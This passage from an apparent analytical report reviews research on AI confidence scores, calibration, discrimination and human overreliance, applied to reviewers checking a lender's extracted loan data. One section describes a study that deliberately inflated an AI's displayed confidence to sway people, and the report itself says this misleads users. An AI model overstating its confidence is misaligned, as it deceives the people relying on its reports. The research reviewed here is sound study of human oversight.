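| One score per answer | 76.6% | 55.1% | 65.7% | 61.7% |
| A score per reasoning step | 82.0% | 51.9% | 66.9% | 64.6% |
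| A score per word | 88.6% | 57.3% | 73.0% | 64.8% |

Per-word scores significantly increased how often people agreed with the machine, from 67.4% to 73.0%. People accepted about 6 points more of the right answers and about 6 points more of the wrong ones. Because half of the answers were wrong, people's overall accuracy stayed about the same. Someone who measured only agreement would have concluded that the display worked.

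The per-step diagram left agreement almost unchanged but reduced checking. People who saw it opened links on 31.8% of questions, compared with 55.7% for those who saw no scores, and searched the web on 24.7% instead of 34.2%. They said more often that they had based their answer on the AI (74.3% against 67.5%), yet they were less confident in their own answers (3.96 out of 5 against 4.25). The researchers think people used the diagram as a substitute for outside checking, and one participant explained that the tool had already summarized the key information.

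None of the displays significantly changed final accuracy. This may be partly because the researchers deliberately left the scores uncalibrated, and uncalibrated scores are often too high. The questions were also hard to answer by searching. One participant reported checking carefully and feeling very confident, but got only half of the answers right.

### What less checking would cost a loan reviewer

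People in the per-step group lost little by checking less, because their checks weren't very effective. A reviewer with the pay stub at hand is in a different position. Suppose the reviewer compares a share *v* of the wrong values with their source, and a share *d* of those comparisons reveal the error. If a comparison is the only way to notice an error, then

$$\text{catch rate} = v\,d$$

Looking up the medical questions often failed to reveal the right answer, but for a monthly income on a clean pay stub, *d* should be close to 1, so the catch rate depends mostly on how often the reviewer looks.

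If a display cut comparisons in the loan example by about 43%, the same proportion by which it cut link-opening, the catch rate would fall from 80% to about 46%. Reviewers would miss about 217 of the 400 errors instead of 80. These figures illustrate the risk and are not a forecast. Glancing at a page on the same screen takes less effort than following a link, so reviewers might be less inclined to skip it.

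The effect also depends on the kind of display. A single score beside a field is most like the per-answer bar, which had no significant effect on agreement or checking. The diagram was more like a panel that lists the evidence behind a score, such as legible print and amounts that add up. Such a panel can look like the record of a completed check, but an after-tax income entered in place of the before-tax one could pass every test on the list.

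### When the evidence is one click away

In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment closer to document review. They asked 208 people to assess eight factual claims with the help of an AI system whose verdicts were wrong half the time. For each claim, people saw the system's verdict, a certainty score and two boxes they could open to see the evidence behind the verdict. They could use the verdict or say that the claim needed more research.

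Almost two thirds of people opened both evidence documents for every claim, and only three people never opened any. Warren and colleagues note that in earlier studies that offered links to outside pages, only 10% to 28% of people followed them. They credit the higher rate in their own study partly to having the evidence in the same window, although people may also have taken fact-checking more seriously than ordinary questions.

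Even so, people used 35.7% of the wrong verdicts and turned down about 27% of the right ones. If every wrong verdict they turned down counts as caught, they caught about 64%.

The scores still influenced people, who used 62.6% of verdicts with a score above 50% and 46.5% of those with a lower one. The researchers had balanced the claims so that high scores were as common on wrong verdicts as on right ones, which made the score useless for deciding which verdicts to use in this set. But everyone saw scores, so the experiment can't show whether people would have used fewer wrong verdicts without them.

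Written explanations also reduced checking, as the diagram did in the medical experiment. Among people who saw only a verdict and a score, 83% opened every document, compared with 55% of those who saw one kind of explanation and 57% of those who saw another. But here, people who read less of the evidence did not use significantly more wrong verdicts. The explanations quoted or summarized the relevant passages, so people could do part of the check without opening a document.

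A cropped image of the source beside each value can do the same on a review screen, but only if it includes enough of the page. If the image shows only "$4,310," the reviewer can confirm that the system copied the number correctly, but needs to see the words "net pay" beside it to notice that it is the wrong number.

### The reviewer's own confidence

Reviewers also rely on their own confidence, which a machine's scores can change. Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *As Confidence Aligns*, had 270 people do the income task in three rounds of 40 cases. They worked alone in the first and last rounds and saw a model's predictions and scores in the second. In every round, they stated their confidence in their own prediction before seeing anything from the model. The model was right 80% of the time, and its scores averaged about 80%. People were right about 64% of the time.

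During the second round, people's average confidence moved toward the model's, falling for some who had been more confident than the model and rising for some who had been less confident. Part of the shift remained in the third round, after the model was gone. The shift happened even when people only watched the model make decisions. Among people who made the final decision themselves, average confidence in that decision was about 3 points from the model's, compared with about 8 points for their initial predictions.

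Since people's accuracy didn't change, most ended up with a less realistic idea of how good they were. In the second round, 201 of the 270 were overconfident but still less confident than the model, so moving toward its confidence level made them more overconfident. In the first round, more confident people had been slightly more accurate (a correlation of 0.17). That relationship was no longer significant in the later rounds, but it was weak to begin with, and Li and colleagues don't report a test of the decline. The experiment had no group that worked with the model without seeing scores, so some of the shift in confidence may have come from practice or from seeing the model's answers.

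Ma and colleagues found that people who were worse at judging their own accuracy accepted more of the machine's wrong answers and rejected more of its right ones. In a later experiment, they trained people to judge their own accuracy more realistically. The training led people to reject fewer right answers and improved their final accuracy, but it didn't reduce how many wrong answers they accepted.

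A reviewer may have a vague feeling that an income is too low for the borrower's job. That feeling is useful because it doesn't come from the extraction system. If months of seeing scores like 97% make the reviewer feel equally sure of everything, fewer values will prompt a second look. Li and colleagues found that people's confidence moved less toward the model's when they learned after each case whether they had been right. Rechecking a sample of fields would give reviewers some of this feedback, and it can also correct their beliefs about the flags.

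### What the person has to know

For scores to improve decisions, the person must know something that the model doesn't. On a yes-or-no question, if the person and the model disagree, exactly one of them is right. Let *m*(*s*) be the model's accuracy on cases with score *s*, *h*(*s*) the person's accuracy on the same cases, and *b*(*s*) the share that both get right. Then the model alone is right on *m*(*s*) − *b*(*s*) of them, and the person alone on *h*(*s*) − *b*(*s*). Someone going by the score should side with the model if

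$$m(s) > h(s)$$

A score can therefore change the best choice only if the model is more accurate than the person at some scores and less accurate at others. In the income experiment by Zhang and colleagues, the model was more accurate than people at every score. People in that position mainly need encouragement to accept more of the model's answers. This may explain why even inflated scores can improve people's decisions, a result that *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) cites from earlier research.

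Zhang and colleagues tried to give half of the participants an advantage over the model by withholding from it whether the person in question was married, and told these participants that they had this extra information. This made no significant difference to final accuracy overall. But the extra information was worth very little, since the model was right 83% of the time in testing without it and 84% with it. The experiment shows that believing one knows more than the model isn't enough to improve accuracy, and it leaves open how much scores would help someone who knows a lot more.

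A reviewer with the original document can know a lot more than the people guessing incomes from census data, who had nothing further to look at. Suppose someone who compares a value with a clean pay stub judges it correctly 97% of the time, whatever its score. At a score of 0.62, this reviewer is far more reliable than a well-calibrated system. At 0.99, the system is slightly more reliable, but if the two disagree, the reviewer can check the pay stub again.

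But the reviewer has this advantage only after looking at the pay stub, and by then the score adds almost nothing. The experiments mostly tested how people choose between their own answer and the machine's. A loan reviewer usually sees the machine's answer first, and the score affects whether the reviewer forms an independent one. So a score of 0.95 on the after-tax figure can discourage the reviewer from reading the pay stub, the one step that would reveal the mistake.

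Before opening a document, a reviewer might know from experience that one payroll company prints take-home pay in larger type than gross pay, and that the system often picks the number in larger type. That is a good reason to check that company's pay stubs whatever the score. A lender could collect such patterns from past corrections and show them beside the fields they affect.

In other cases, the reviewer can't read the document any better than the system can. If a digit is smudged on the scan, the system may give the field a low score, but the reviewer's guess from the same scan adds little. The low score is then useful only if it leads the reviewer to ask for a clearer copy or find the figure in another document, such as the borrower's bank statement.

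## What calibration can and cannot do for a reviewer

Good calibration lets a reviewer read a score of 0.97 as a 97% chance that the field is correct. It also helps a lender set thresholds and predict how many errors remain, but it is much less useful for finding them.

### Measuring calibration error

The usual measure is *expected calibration error* (ECE). An analyst sorts values into groups with similar scores, compares each group's average score with the share of its values that are right, and averages the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

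$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{n_m}{n}\,\bigl|\,\text{acc}_m - \text{conf}_m\,\bigr|$$

Here *n*ₘ is the number of values in group *m*, *n* the total, accₘ the share that are right and confₘ the average score. Suppose the lender in the loan example flags fields that score below 0.7, and its 20,000 fields have these scores:

| | Fields | Average score | Share right | Gap | Weighted gap |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
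| Flagged | 1,000 | 0.560 | 0.760 | 0.200 | 0.010 |
| Not flagged, lower scores | 1,000 | 0.740 | 0.940 | 0.200 | 0.010 |
| Not flagged, higher scores | 18,000 | 0.984 | 0.994 | 0.010 | 0.009 |
| Total | 20,000 | | 0.980 | | 0.029 |

These scores are too low in every group, by one point for 90% of the fields and by 20 points for the doubtful fields. The ECE is only 0.029 because most fields are in the group with the one-point gap. The maximum calibration error, which is the largest gap in any group, is 0.20.

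To correct such scores, engineers take values they know to be right or wrong and fit a curve that converts each raw score into a more accurate one. Platt scaling uses an S-shaped curve, while isotonic regression allows any curve that never slopes downward. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* applied isotonic regression to a model that predicts rain and another that predicts loan defaults. ECE fell from 0.089 to 0.008 for rain and from 0.064 to 0.006 for loans. Both models remained about 80% accurate.

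In the loan example, the curve would turn 0.56 into 0.76 and 0.74 into 0.94. The lender would then have to raise its threshold from 0.7, because otherwise many of the 1,000 doubtful fields would score above it and lose their flags.

### Good calibration, useless flags

A rising curve changes the scores but not their order. The 1,000 lowest-scoring fields are the same before and after the correction, so if the lender flags those fields, the same 160 errors go unflagged.

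A perfectly calibrated system can still fail to discriminate between correct and incorrect fields. If it gives all 20,000 fields a score of 0.98 and 98% of them are correct, its ECE is zero, but the lender can only flag every field or none.

Suppose another system gives each of the 400 wrong values 0.97 and each of the 19,600 right ones 0.99. The 0.97 scores make no sense as probabilities, because every value that gets one is wrong. The system's ECE is 0.029, the same as in the table, but flagging every value scored below 0.98 would catch all the errors and nothing else. A buyer who chose between these two systems by ECE alone would pick the other one, which is useless.

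Some real scores come close to the useless case. *SpanUQ* tested a method that asks a language model whether its own claims are true and uses the probability of "True" as the score. The model favored "True" for 93.8% of its claims, and the score's AUROC was 0.526, barely better than chance.

### What calibrated scores are good for

By the earlier cost rule, a check is worthwhile if *p·q·C* > *k*, where *p* is the chance of an error, *q* the chance of noticing it, *C* its cost if missed and *k* the cost of the check. With calibrated scores, *p* is simply 1 − *s*, so the lender should have a field checked if its score is below

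$$s^{*} = 1 - \frac{k}{q\,C}$$

If a check costs 20 cents and reveals 80% of errors, the threshold is 0.95 for a field where a missed error costs $5, and 0.995 where it costs $50. The lender can therefore set a separate threshold for each kind of field, but it needs scores that are accurate near the top of the scale. If values scored 0.99 are right only 98% of the time, the risk of error is twice what the score implies, yet this difference adds at most 0.01 to the ECE.

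Calibrated scores also predict how many errors to expect. In the loan example, the scores for the 19,000 unflagged fields average about 0.992, which implies about 160 errors and matches the actual count. But calibration doesn't show which fields contain those errors, and it doesn't remove them. Unflagged fields with calibrated scores could be free of errors only if every score were exactly 1.

A reviewer may nevertheless read "99%" as "checked." Each loan file has about 19 unflagged fields, and if errors are independent, the chance that at least one of them is wrong is

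$$1 - 0.9916^{19} \approx 0.15$$

So about one file in seven would contain an unflagged error, even though the confidence scores on the screen were all accurate and nearly all high.

### When people see misleading scores

Badly calibrated scores can do harm, and people often don't notice the bad calibration. Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, asked 126 people to identify the city in a photo from three choices. They answered, saw an AI's suggestion with a confidence score, and answered again. The AI was right 70% of the time in all three groups, but its average confidence score was 60% in one, 70% in another and 80% in the third.

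| Average score shown | Suggestions adopted | Gain in accuracy from the AI |
|---|---:|---:|
| 60% (too low) | 40% | 6.5 points |
| 70% (accurate) | 57% | 11.9 points |
| 80% (too high) | 70% | 7.2 points |

Scores that were 10 points too high or too low reduced people's accuracy by about 5 points. Only 26% of those who saw the inflated scores recognized that they were too high, and most thought the scores were about right.

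In a second experiment, the researchers told another 126 people whether the AI was overconfident or underconfident, and in a practice phase showed them after each photo whether its answer was right. About three quarters now recognized the problem. They were less likely to follow wrong suggestions from the overconfident AI, but they also trusted its predictions less and turned down more of its good ones. Their accuracy did not improve significantly. For a lender, this suggests that telling reviewers the scores run high is a poor substitute for correcting the scores.

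### Learning from experience

People may do better if they can work out the correction for themselves. In *Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026), 200 people watched a one-second animation of colored dots, saw an AI's answer about which color had the most, and judged whether the AI was right. The colors had equal numbers of dots, so the AI's confidence score was the only useful clue. The AI was right half the time, and people learned the outcome after each of 50 trials.

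| Kind of score | Correct judgments, first 10 trials | Correct judgments, last 10 trials |
|---|---:|---:|
| Centered on 50% | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed (high scores on wrong answers) | 42% | 69% |

People who saw inflated scores accepted 62% of the AI's wrong answers at first but only 19% by the end. Reversed scores were much harder to learn, and 44% of the people who saw them did not reach 60% accuracy over the last 20 trials.

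Li and Steyvers explain the learning with a simple model. If the AI displays confidence *c*, a person believes it is right with probability *v*, where

$$\log\frac{v}{1-v} = b + w\,\log\frac{c}{1-c}$$

*b* is the person's general trust in the AI, and *w* is how strongly the person responds to differences in its scores. Someone who takes the scores at face value has *b* = 0 and *w* = 1. After each trial, the person compares *v* with the outcome and adjusts both numbers in proportion to the surprise. With inflated scores, *b* fell from 0.62 to −1.9, which means people learned to discount them.

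A loan reviewer would find this harder, because adjusting requires seeing outcomes, and reviewers mostly see outcomes for flagged fields. From these they can learn what low scores mean, but not how far to trust high ones.

The scores in the dot experiment also separated right answers from wrong ones almost perfectly. Their AUROC, calculated from the published settings, was about 0.998, compared with 0.54 to 0.74 for the single-model signals in the bank tests by Jin and colleagues. Participants therefore only had to find the right cutoff. The experiment shows that people can correct for poor calibration if they get prompt feedback, but practice would not let them make up for poor discrimination using the scores alone.

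### Does calibrating the scores change what people do?

*Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* tested whether calibrating a system's scores changes how people respond to them. In one experiment, 150 people saw a forecast of the chance of rain and rated how likely they were to cancel an outdoor activity. In the other, 175 people rated how likely they were to approve a loan, saw the predicted chance of repayment, and could then change their rating. Everyone judged 20 cases and learned the outcome of each.

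Calibrating the model made almost no difference to how closely people's ratings followed its predictions. The correlation rose slightly for rain and fell slightly for loans. Trust in the model didn't change significantly either. This isn't very surprising, since the original scores were off by only 6 to 9 points on average, and each person saw only 20 of them.

Adjusting the calibrated scores for how people perceive probability did have an effect. Prospect theory, a theory of how people make risky choices, holds that people treat high probabilities as lower than they are and low ones as higher. With the setting used in the study, 90% feels like about 79%, and 99% like about 95%. The researchers therefore exaggerated the calibrated scores so that people would perceive the true probability. In both experiments, ratings then followed the predictions significantly more closely than with calibration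 alone.

This result counts somewhat against the worry that reviewers read "99%" as "checked," because prospect theory predicts that they will give it too little weight. But a person weighing a single forecast may respond differently from a reviewer who has seen thousands of fields marked 99%, nearly all of them right. The study also did not measure whether following the predictions more closely led to better decisions. The correlation itself is hard to interpret, because spreading scores toward the ends of the scale can raise it without any change in how people think.

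General trust can affect people's decisions even when the scores are well calibrated. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) had people answer 30 questions each with a simulated AI. Thirty people answered science questions with a calibrated AI, 30 did so with an overconfident one, and 20 doctors diagnosed patients from written descriptions with a calibrated one. After each question, people saw the right answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

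In all three groups, the higher people's trust, the more often they switched to the AI's answer when it disagreed with their own. The correlations ranged from 0.80 to 0.95, but they use averages at each level of trust, which hide much of the variation between individual decisions. Doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower, even though its scores were calibrated. The study can't show how much overconfidence worsens this problem, because the overconfident AI was also less accurate (64% against 71%) and the study did not test the two against each other.

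Srinivasan and Thomason also tried to counter excessive trust. When a person's trust was above 8, the AI gave reasons why its answer might be wrong, or the screen made the person wait 10 seconds before the final decision. Both reduced overreliance. Giving the reasons every time worked less well, perhaps because people stopped reading them closely. A lender could use pauses only for reviewers who have gone a long time without rejecting a value. But trust is hard to infer from behavior, and none of the researchers' methods was good at detecting when it was high or low.

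### Exaggerating on purpose

Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022), in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, found that inflated confidence scores can improve the decisions of people who give good advice too little weight. Their four tasks, each with two possible answers, were dating paintings, recognizing cities, spotting sarcasm and guessing incomes. The "AI" advice was the average answer of earlier participants, which was fairly well calibrated and more accurate than a typical individual.

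The researchers first collected about 7,900 responses from 246 people and found that people changed their answer, or how sure they were of it, only about half of the time after seeing the advice. They trained a small neural network to predict these changes and used it to find the most helpful way to distort the scores. If *A* is the log-odds of the advice being right, the displayed confidence was

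$$g(A) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\alpha A+\beta)}}$$

With *α* = 1 and *β* = 0, the score is unchanged. A larger *α* makes it rise faster, and a larger *β* raises its minimum. If *β* is 1, the displayed score is never below 73%. The best settings made the advice look more certain than it was, but never changed which answer it recommended.

In tests with 200 new participants in the United States, people who saw inflated scores generally improved more than those who saw the original scores. Among 100 people in Britain, final accuracy with inflated scores was 8.5 points higher for paintings and 1.7 points higher for cities. The improvement in accuracy was statistically significant for the two countries combined (*p* = .009).

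A short calculation shows when such a push should help. Let *m* be the accuracy of the advice and *h* the person's own accuracy. If exaggeration makes people switch to the advice in an extra share *x* of all disagreements, chosen without regard to who is right, accuracy changes by

$$x\,(m-h)$$

For paintings, the advice was right 90% of the time and people were right 64% of the time, so if people switched to the advice in another tenth of disagreements, they would gain about 2.6 points. For sarcasm, the advice was right 78% of the time and people 73%, so they would gain about half a point. Vodrahalli and colleagues did find larger benefits in the two tasks where the advice was most accurate.

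The formula also suggests why inflated scores lowered accuracy in the city-photo experiment by Li and colleagues. According to their statistical breakdown, adopting more suggestions would by itself have raised accuracy by about 2.9 points, but following more wrong suggestions lowered it by about 6.2. The extra switching was evidently more harmful than the formula assumes.

Exaggerating the system's confidence is a bad idea when the reviewer has the pay stub at hand. If the reviewer judges 97% of flagged fields correctly after looking at the source and the system is right on 76%, settling an extra tenth of their disagreements in the system's favor would lower accuracy by about 2 points. Higher scores could also discourage the reviewer from checking unflagged fields.

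Exaggeration also misleads the user, as Vodrahalli and colleagues acknowledge. They say their method is not suitable for practical use and that they did not test experts or how people adapt over time. The dot experiment suggests that people who get feedback would learn to discount the inflated scores, so the benefit might disappear. The lender would also be unable to use the displayed scores to set thresholds or predict errors.

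### A weaker assistant that did no worse

Noticing a very confident mistake can also make people more careful. Desmond, Ashktorab and colleagues (2021), in *Increasing the Speed and Accuracy of Data Labeling*, had 54 people sort 79 customer messages into 21 categories, such as "Network Complaints." Some worked alone, while others saw the five categories an assistant rated most likely, with bars showing its confidence. A weak assistant put the right category first for 44% of messages and a strong one for 59%.

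People labeled 79% of messages correctly with the weak assistant, 78% with the strong one and 72% with no help. The difference between the two assistants was not significant. When the weak assistant's first choice was wrong, people accepted it 11% of the time, compared with 26% for the strong assistant. That is about five accepted errors per person with the weak assistant and between eight and nine with the strong one, although the strong one made fewer errors.

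The weak assistant was also more confident, whether it was right or wrong. Desmond and colleagues suggest that its confident mistakes made people suspicious. But the strong assistant probably got the easy messages right and failed mainly on ambiguous ones, where its mistakes would have been more plausible. The experiment can't separate the effect of more plausible mistakes from the effect of the confidence scores.

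Either explanation matters to a lender that upgrades its extraction model. The new model may make fewer obvious mistakes, which would give reviewers less reason to be suspicious, and its remaining errors may be harder to spot. An experiment in which the assistant was wrong about half the time is weak evidence of how people would respond to confident errors in 2% of fields when they would never see most of those errors.

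### Errors that repeat on every run

Language models make some mistakes very consistently. Suppose a model gives the same wrong answer with probability *π* each time it reads a page. The chance that *k* runs all agree on that answer is

$$\pi^{k}$$

If a smudge makes the model read the same wrong digit 60% of the time, five runs will all give that digit only about 8% of the time. But if the model mistakes the after-tax figure for monthly income 99% of the time, five runs will all make that mistake 95% of the time. Twenty runs will all make it 82% of the time, and if just one of the 20 differs, agreement is still 95%.

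*SpanUQ* shows how common such errors can be. Researchers at Amazon and Northeastern University had the language model Qwen3-14B answer questions, then generated 20 more answers to each question. A second model judged whether each new answer supported or contradicted each claim in the original answer. Five people outside the project then checked 2,000 of the claims against outside sources.

| Share of new answers that contradicted the claim | Claims | Share wrong | Wrong claims, approx. |
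|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Under 20% | 1,562 | 5.8% | 91 |
| 20% to under 40% | 122 | 36.1% | 44 |
| 40% to under 60% | 66 | 47.0% | 31 |
| 60% to under 80% | 81 | 72.8% | 59 |
| 80% or more | 169 | 87.6% | 148 |

The more the answers disagreed, the more likely the claim was to be wrong, so repeated sampling does help identify errors. Still, about a quarter of the errors were in the group with the least disagreement. Flagging every claim that at least half of the answers contradicted would have covered about 61% of the errors, almost the same flag recall as in the loan example.

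Running a model 20 times takes a lot of compute, so the researchers trained a small add-on to predict the disagreement between runs from the model's internal activity during a single run. It ranked claims better than the methods they compared it with. Setting aside the 20% of claims it rated most uncertain lowered the error rate from 18.6% to 10.5%. Among the 40% it rated least uncertain, 6.3% were still wrong. The researchers note that their training labels can't capture errors that the model repeats in every run. A lender should therefore calibrate its scores against values that someone has checked, since scores calibrated against agreement between runs would miss the same errors.

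Larger models don't necessarily solve the problem. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, tested nine older open models of different sizes on science and trivia questions. They counted an error as self-consistent if 15 random samples all gave the same wrong answer as the model's main response. Larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but about as many self-consistent ones, or slightly more. Repeated sampling therefore misses a larger share of the errors that larger models make.

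A score based on agreement between samples detected errors that varied between samples with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 across four models. For self-consistent errors, which recur across samples, the AUROC was 0.36 to 0.54, about as good as guessing or worse. Adding evidence from a different model helped, because models seldom share these errors. Llama 3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent one. A second model might catch the after-tax income. But if the lender writes only "monthly income" in the instructions, both models could reasonably choose the same wrong figure.

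*SpanUQ* describes overreliance as most dangerous for these repeated errors, because the screen doesn't highlight them. It recommends that designers explain that low uncertainty doesn't guarantee correctness, and avoid any visual style that makes unflagged text look verified. A green "99%" beside the wrong income would go against both recommendations.

### When the documents change

Calibration corrects the model's confidence scores with a curve fitted to a sample of checked fields. The curve stays accurate only while new documents resemble the ones in that sample.

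The first is that errors become more common overall. Suppose the lender starts accepting phone photos of documents, and the share of wrong fields rises from 2% to 6%. Assume that right values get the same range of scores as before, and that wrong values do too. Flag recall then stays at 60% and discrimination doesn't change. But 1,000 files now contain 1,200 errors, and 480 of them are unflagged, while the number expected from the displayed scores is still only about 160. A value in the unflagged group is now wrong 2.6% of the time, about three times as often as expected from its score.

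The lender can detect this by rechecking unflagged fields at random. In a sample of 1,000, it would expect to find about 8 errors before the change and 26 after. Refitting the curve to recently checked fields would correct the scores.

The second is that the system starts making a new kind of mistake. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 files come from a payroll company whose pay stubs show take-home pay more prominently, and the system enters after-tax income for all 50 with a score of 0.95. If those fields would otherwise have been correct, the lender now has 210 unflagged errors instead of 160, and flag recall falls from 60% to 53%.

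An overall calibration check would probably miss this. Fifty new errors among 20,000 fields can raise ECE by at most 0.0025. Among the 1,000 income fields, they can raise it by 0.05. Among incomes from the new company, the gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.95. A lender therefore needs to measure calibration separately for each important field and type of document.

Scores can also become worse at ranking errors on new material. Tan and colleagues trained error detectors on one set of quiz questions and tested them on another. For self-consistent errors, these detectors had a lower AUROC than detectors trained and tested on the same set in seven of eight comparisons. The average drop across all eight was about 0.06. The size of the drop could be quite different for loan documents.

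A new extraction model can cause the same problems even if the documents don't change, because a score of 0.9 from one model may not mean the same as 0.9 from another. Reviewers may also have to relearn what the scores mean, since someone who has learned to discount inflated scores may keep doing so after the lender has corrected them.

Fitting one new curve to all fields wouldn't help much with the payroll company, because its wrong incomes have the same score as many correct values. A separate curve for that company's pay stubs would reduce their income scores to almost zero, so the system would flag them all. Unlike a single curve, separate curves can change the order of fields from different sources, and so improve discrimination as well as calibration. The lender would need checked examples from each company. Three or four pay stubs would be enough to reveal the problem here, because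 the system gets every income from the new company wrong.

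## Show the scores, or use them only to route?

A lender with confidence scores can show them to reviewers, turn them into flags, or use them only for routing. The choice affects how much checking the lender pays for and which errors stay in its records.

### Five arrangements for the same 1,000 files

In the loan example, the system gets 400 of 20,000 fields wrong and flags 1,000 fields, which contain 240 of the errors. Suppose each check costs 20 cents. As before, assume that reviewers catch 80% of errors when they see no flags. With flags, they catch 91% of the errors in flagged fields and 69% of the rest.

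If the screen shows a score beside every value, reviewers go through whole files, which costs $4,000. Nobody seems to have measured catch rates for forms displayed this way, so any estimate of the errors missed is a guess. Suppose, as in the earlier discussion of graded marks, that the 1,000 fields just above the threshold contain 60 of the 160 unflagged errors. If the scores lead reviewers to check those fields as closely as flagged ones, about 58 errors remain. But if high scores reassure reviewers so much that they catch only half of the errors in the other 18,000 fields, about 77 remain.

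When reviewers see only the flags, they see the same files and the lender pays the same $4,000. About 71 errors remain, 22 in flagged fields and 50 in unflagged fields.

With routing only, reviewers see a queue of 1,000 doubtful fields, each with its source document but no score. The lender accepts the other 19,000 without review and pays $200. If reviewers catch 91% of the errors in the queue, they miss 22, and all 160 unflagged errors also remain, for a total of about 182. Routing prevents attentional narrowing only because nobody reads the unflagged fields, so the catch rate in those fields falls from 80% to zero.

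The lender could also add 1,000 randomly chosen unflagged fields to the queue, without marking which fields were flagged. That doubles the cost to $400, and the extra fields contain only about eight errors. About 174 errors remain if reviewers still catch 91% of the errors in the fields they review, or 201 if the catch rate falls back to 80% without the marks. The random fields are useful mainly for estimating how many errors the lender accepts without review.

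Finally, reviewers could check every field without scores, then recheck the flagged fields once the flags are shown. That takes 21,000 checks and costs $4,200. If the first check catches 80% of unflagged errors and the second raises the catch rate for flagged errors to 91%, only about 54 errors remain.

| Arrangement | Checks | Cost | Errors left |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Scores on every field | 20,000 | $4,000 | 58 to 77 |
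| Flags only | 20,000 | $4,000 | 71 |
| Routing only | 1,000 | $200 | 182 |
| Routing plus 1,000 random fields | 2,000 | $400 | 174 to 201 |
| First check, then flags | 21,000 | $4,200 | 54 |

Using the scores only to route fields to reviewers leaves about two and a half times as many errors as showing flags does, but it requires one twentieth as many checks. It is also by far the best option when the lender can make few checks. With only 1,000 checks, reviewers would catch 218 errors if the lender used the scores to pick the fields, and about 16 if it picked them at random.

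The cheapest arrangement depends on the cost of a missed error. Among routing only, flags only, and a first check followed by flags, routing only has the lowest total cost if a missed error costs less than about $31. Above that, a first check followed by flags is cheapest. On these figures, flags only can be cheapest only if reviewers save time by skipping unflagged fields. If skipping explains the whole 11-point fall in the catch rate, flags only is cheapest when a missed error costs between about $30 and $41.

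The 91% catch rate for the queue is also uncertain. Reviewers might do better, because nearly a quarter of the fields in the queue are wrong, compared with 2% of all fields, and Kunar and colleagues found that people missed far fewer cancers when cancers were common. But a reviewer who sees one field at a time can't notice that the income is too low for the deposits on the bank statement.

### A first look without flags

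The main evidence for showing flags after a reviewer's first answer comes from *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*. Twenty people with no medical training judged 1,000 mammograms in each of two conditions, and one image in ten contained a cancer. In one condition, the software's red boxes appeared with the image. In the other, people answered first, then saw the image again with any boxes and answered a second time. A box surrounded 60 of the 100 cancers. Another 20 images with a cancer had a box in the wrong place, and the remaining 20 had no box.

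People missed 21% of cancers when they searched before seeing the boxes and 29% when the boxes were there from the start, with no significant difference in false reports. The improvement came from images where the box was in the wrong place. When the box was in the right place, people who searched first missed 11% of cancers instead of 6%, perhaps because they were reluctant to change their first answer. When there was no box, the order made no significant difference.

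The overall improvement may be smaller than it looks. If the 21% and 29% give equal weight to the three kinds of image, as the study's main statistical test does, they understate how common correct boxes were. Weighted by the actual number of images of each kind, the miss rates would be about 17% and 20%.

For a lender, the result on images without boxes is discouraging, because those images correspond to files without flags. Every condition in the experiment used boxes, so we can't tell whether people's first search was as careful as it would have been without software. They may have searched less carefully if they expected the software to catch what they missed. The study cites eye tracking by Du-Crow and colleagues, who found that people looked at less of an image when they knew marks would follow. In the loan example, checking a file before seeing its flags is no better than seeing them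 immediately if the catch rate for unflagged errors drops to 69%.

The second look was also brief. People spent about 1.3 seconds on their first answer and 0.5 seconds on their second, so they were not searching the image again. A lender could make the second look more useful by requiring reviewers to open the source document for each flagged field.

It should also make that step compulsory. In another experiment in the same study, people could choose to see the boxes after their first answer, and did so for only 34% of images. They missed 32% of cancers, compared with 26% when the boxes appeared automatically, but made fewer false reports (17% compared with 30%).

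### What to tell reviewers about a routed field

Routing hides the score, but a reviewer with a queue of doubtful fields still knows that the system doubted each one. The lender also has to decide whether to show the extracted value. Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, tested the effect of showing people each piece of information. Participants judged whether photos from automatic wildlife cameras in the Serengeti contained an animal. An AI model had deferred on all 80 photos, meaning that it left the decision to a person because its own answer was unreliable. For each photo, participants saw the model's prediction, a message that it had deferred, both or neither.

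Accuracy improved significantly when people knew that the model had deferred but didn't see its prediction. This suggests that reviewers should be told a field is doubtful and read the value from the document without seeing what the system extracted.

However, Bondi and colleagues chose the photos so that the model was wrong on half of them. Predictions no better than a coin toss can mislead people without giving them any useful information. In the loan example, 76% of flagged values are right, so hiding them removes more useful information than hiding the photo predictions did.

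A lender can avoid losing that information by hiding the value only at first. The reviewer types the income from the pay stub, and the software compares it with the extracted value. The lender accepts the value if the two match, and someone looks again if they differ. An error remains only if the person and the system make the same mistake, or if the second look misses it. Typing takes longer than confirming, but even at twice the cost, reviewing the 1,000 flagged fields would cost only $400. The method doesn't help if the instructions specify only "monthly income" and the reviewer copies the after-tax figure, as the system did.

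Hiding some values can cause a different kind of error. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) asked 259 clinicians to treat patients who were short of breath. A patient could have any combination of pneumonia, heart failure and a chronic lung disease, or none of them, so an AI model made a separate prediction for each condition, much as an extraction system fills several fields from one document.

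Each clinician treated three patients without AI and then six with it. One group saw every prediction. For the other group, the researchers replaced all the wrong predictions and a few right ones with the message "the model defers to you".

For conditions where the model's prediction was wrong or withheld, clinicians made the right treatment decision 62% of the time without AI and 50% when they saw the prediction. Withholding it recovered only part of the loss. When it was withheld, clinicians also failed to give a needed treatment significantly more often than without AI, especially if they had never used AI in their practice. They seem to have taken the missing prediction as a sign that the patient didn't have the condition, although all of them had to confirm before starting that a withheld prediction could be positive or negative.

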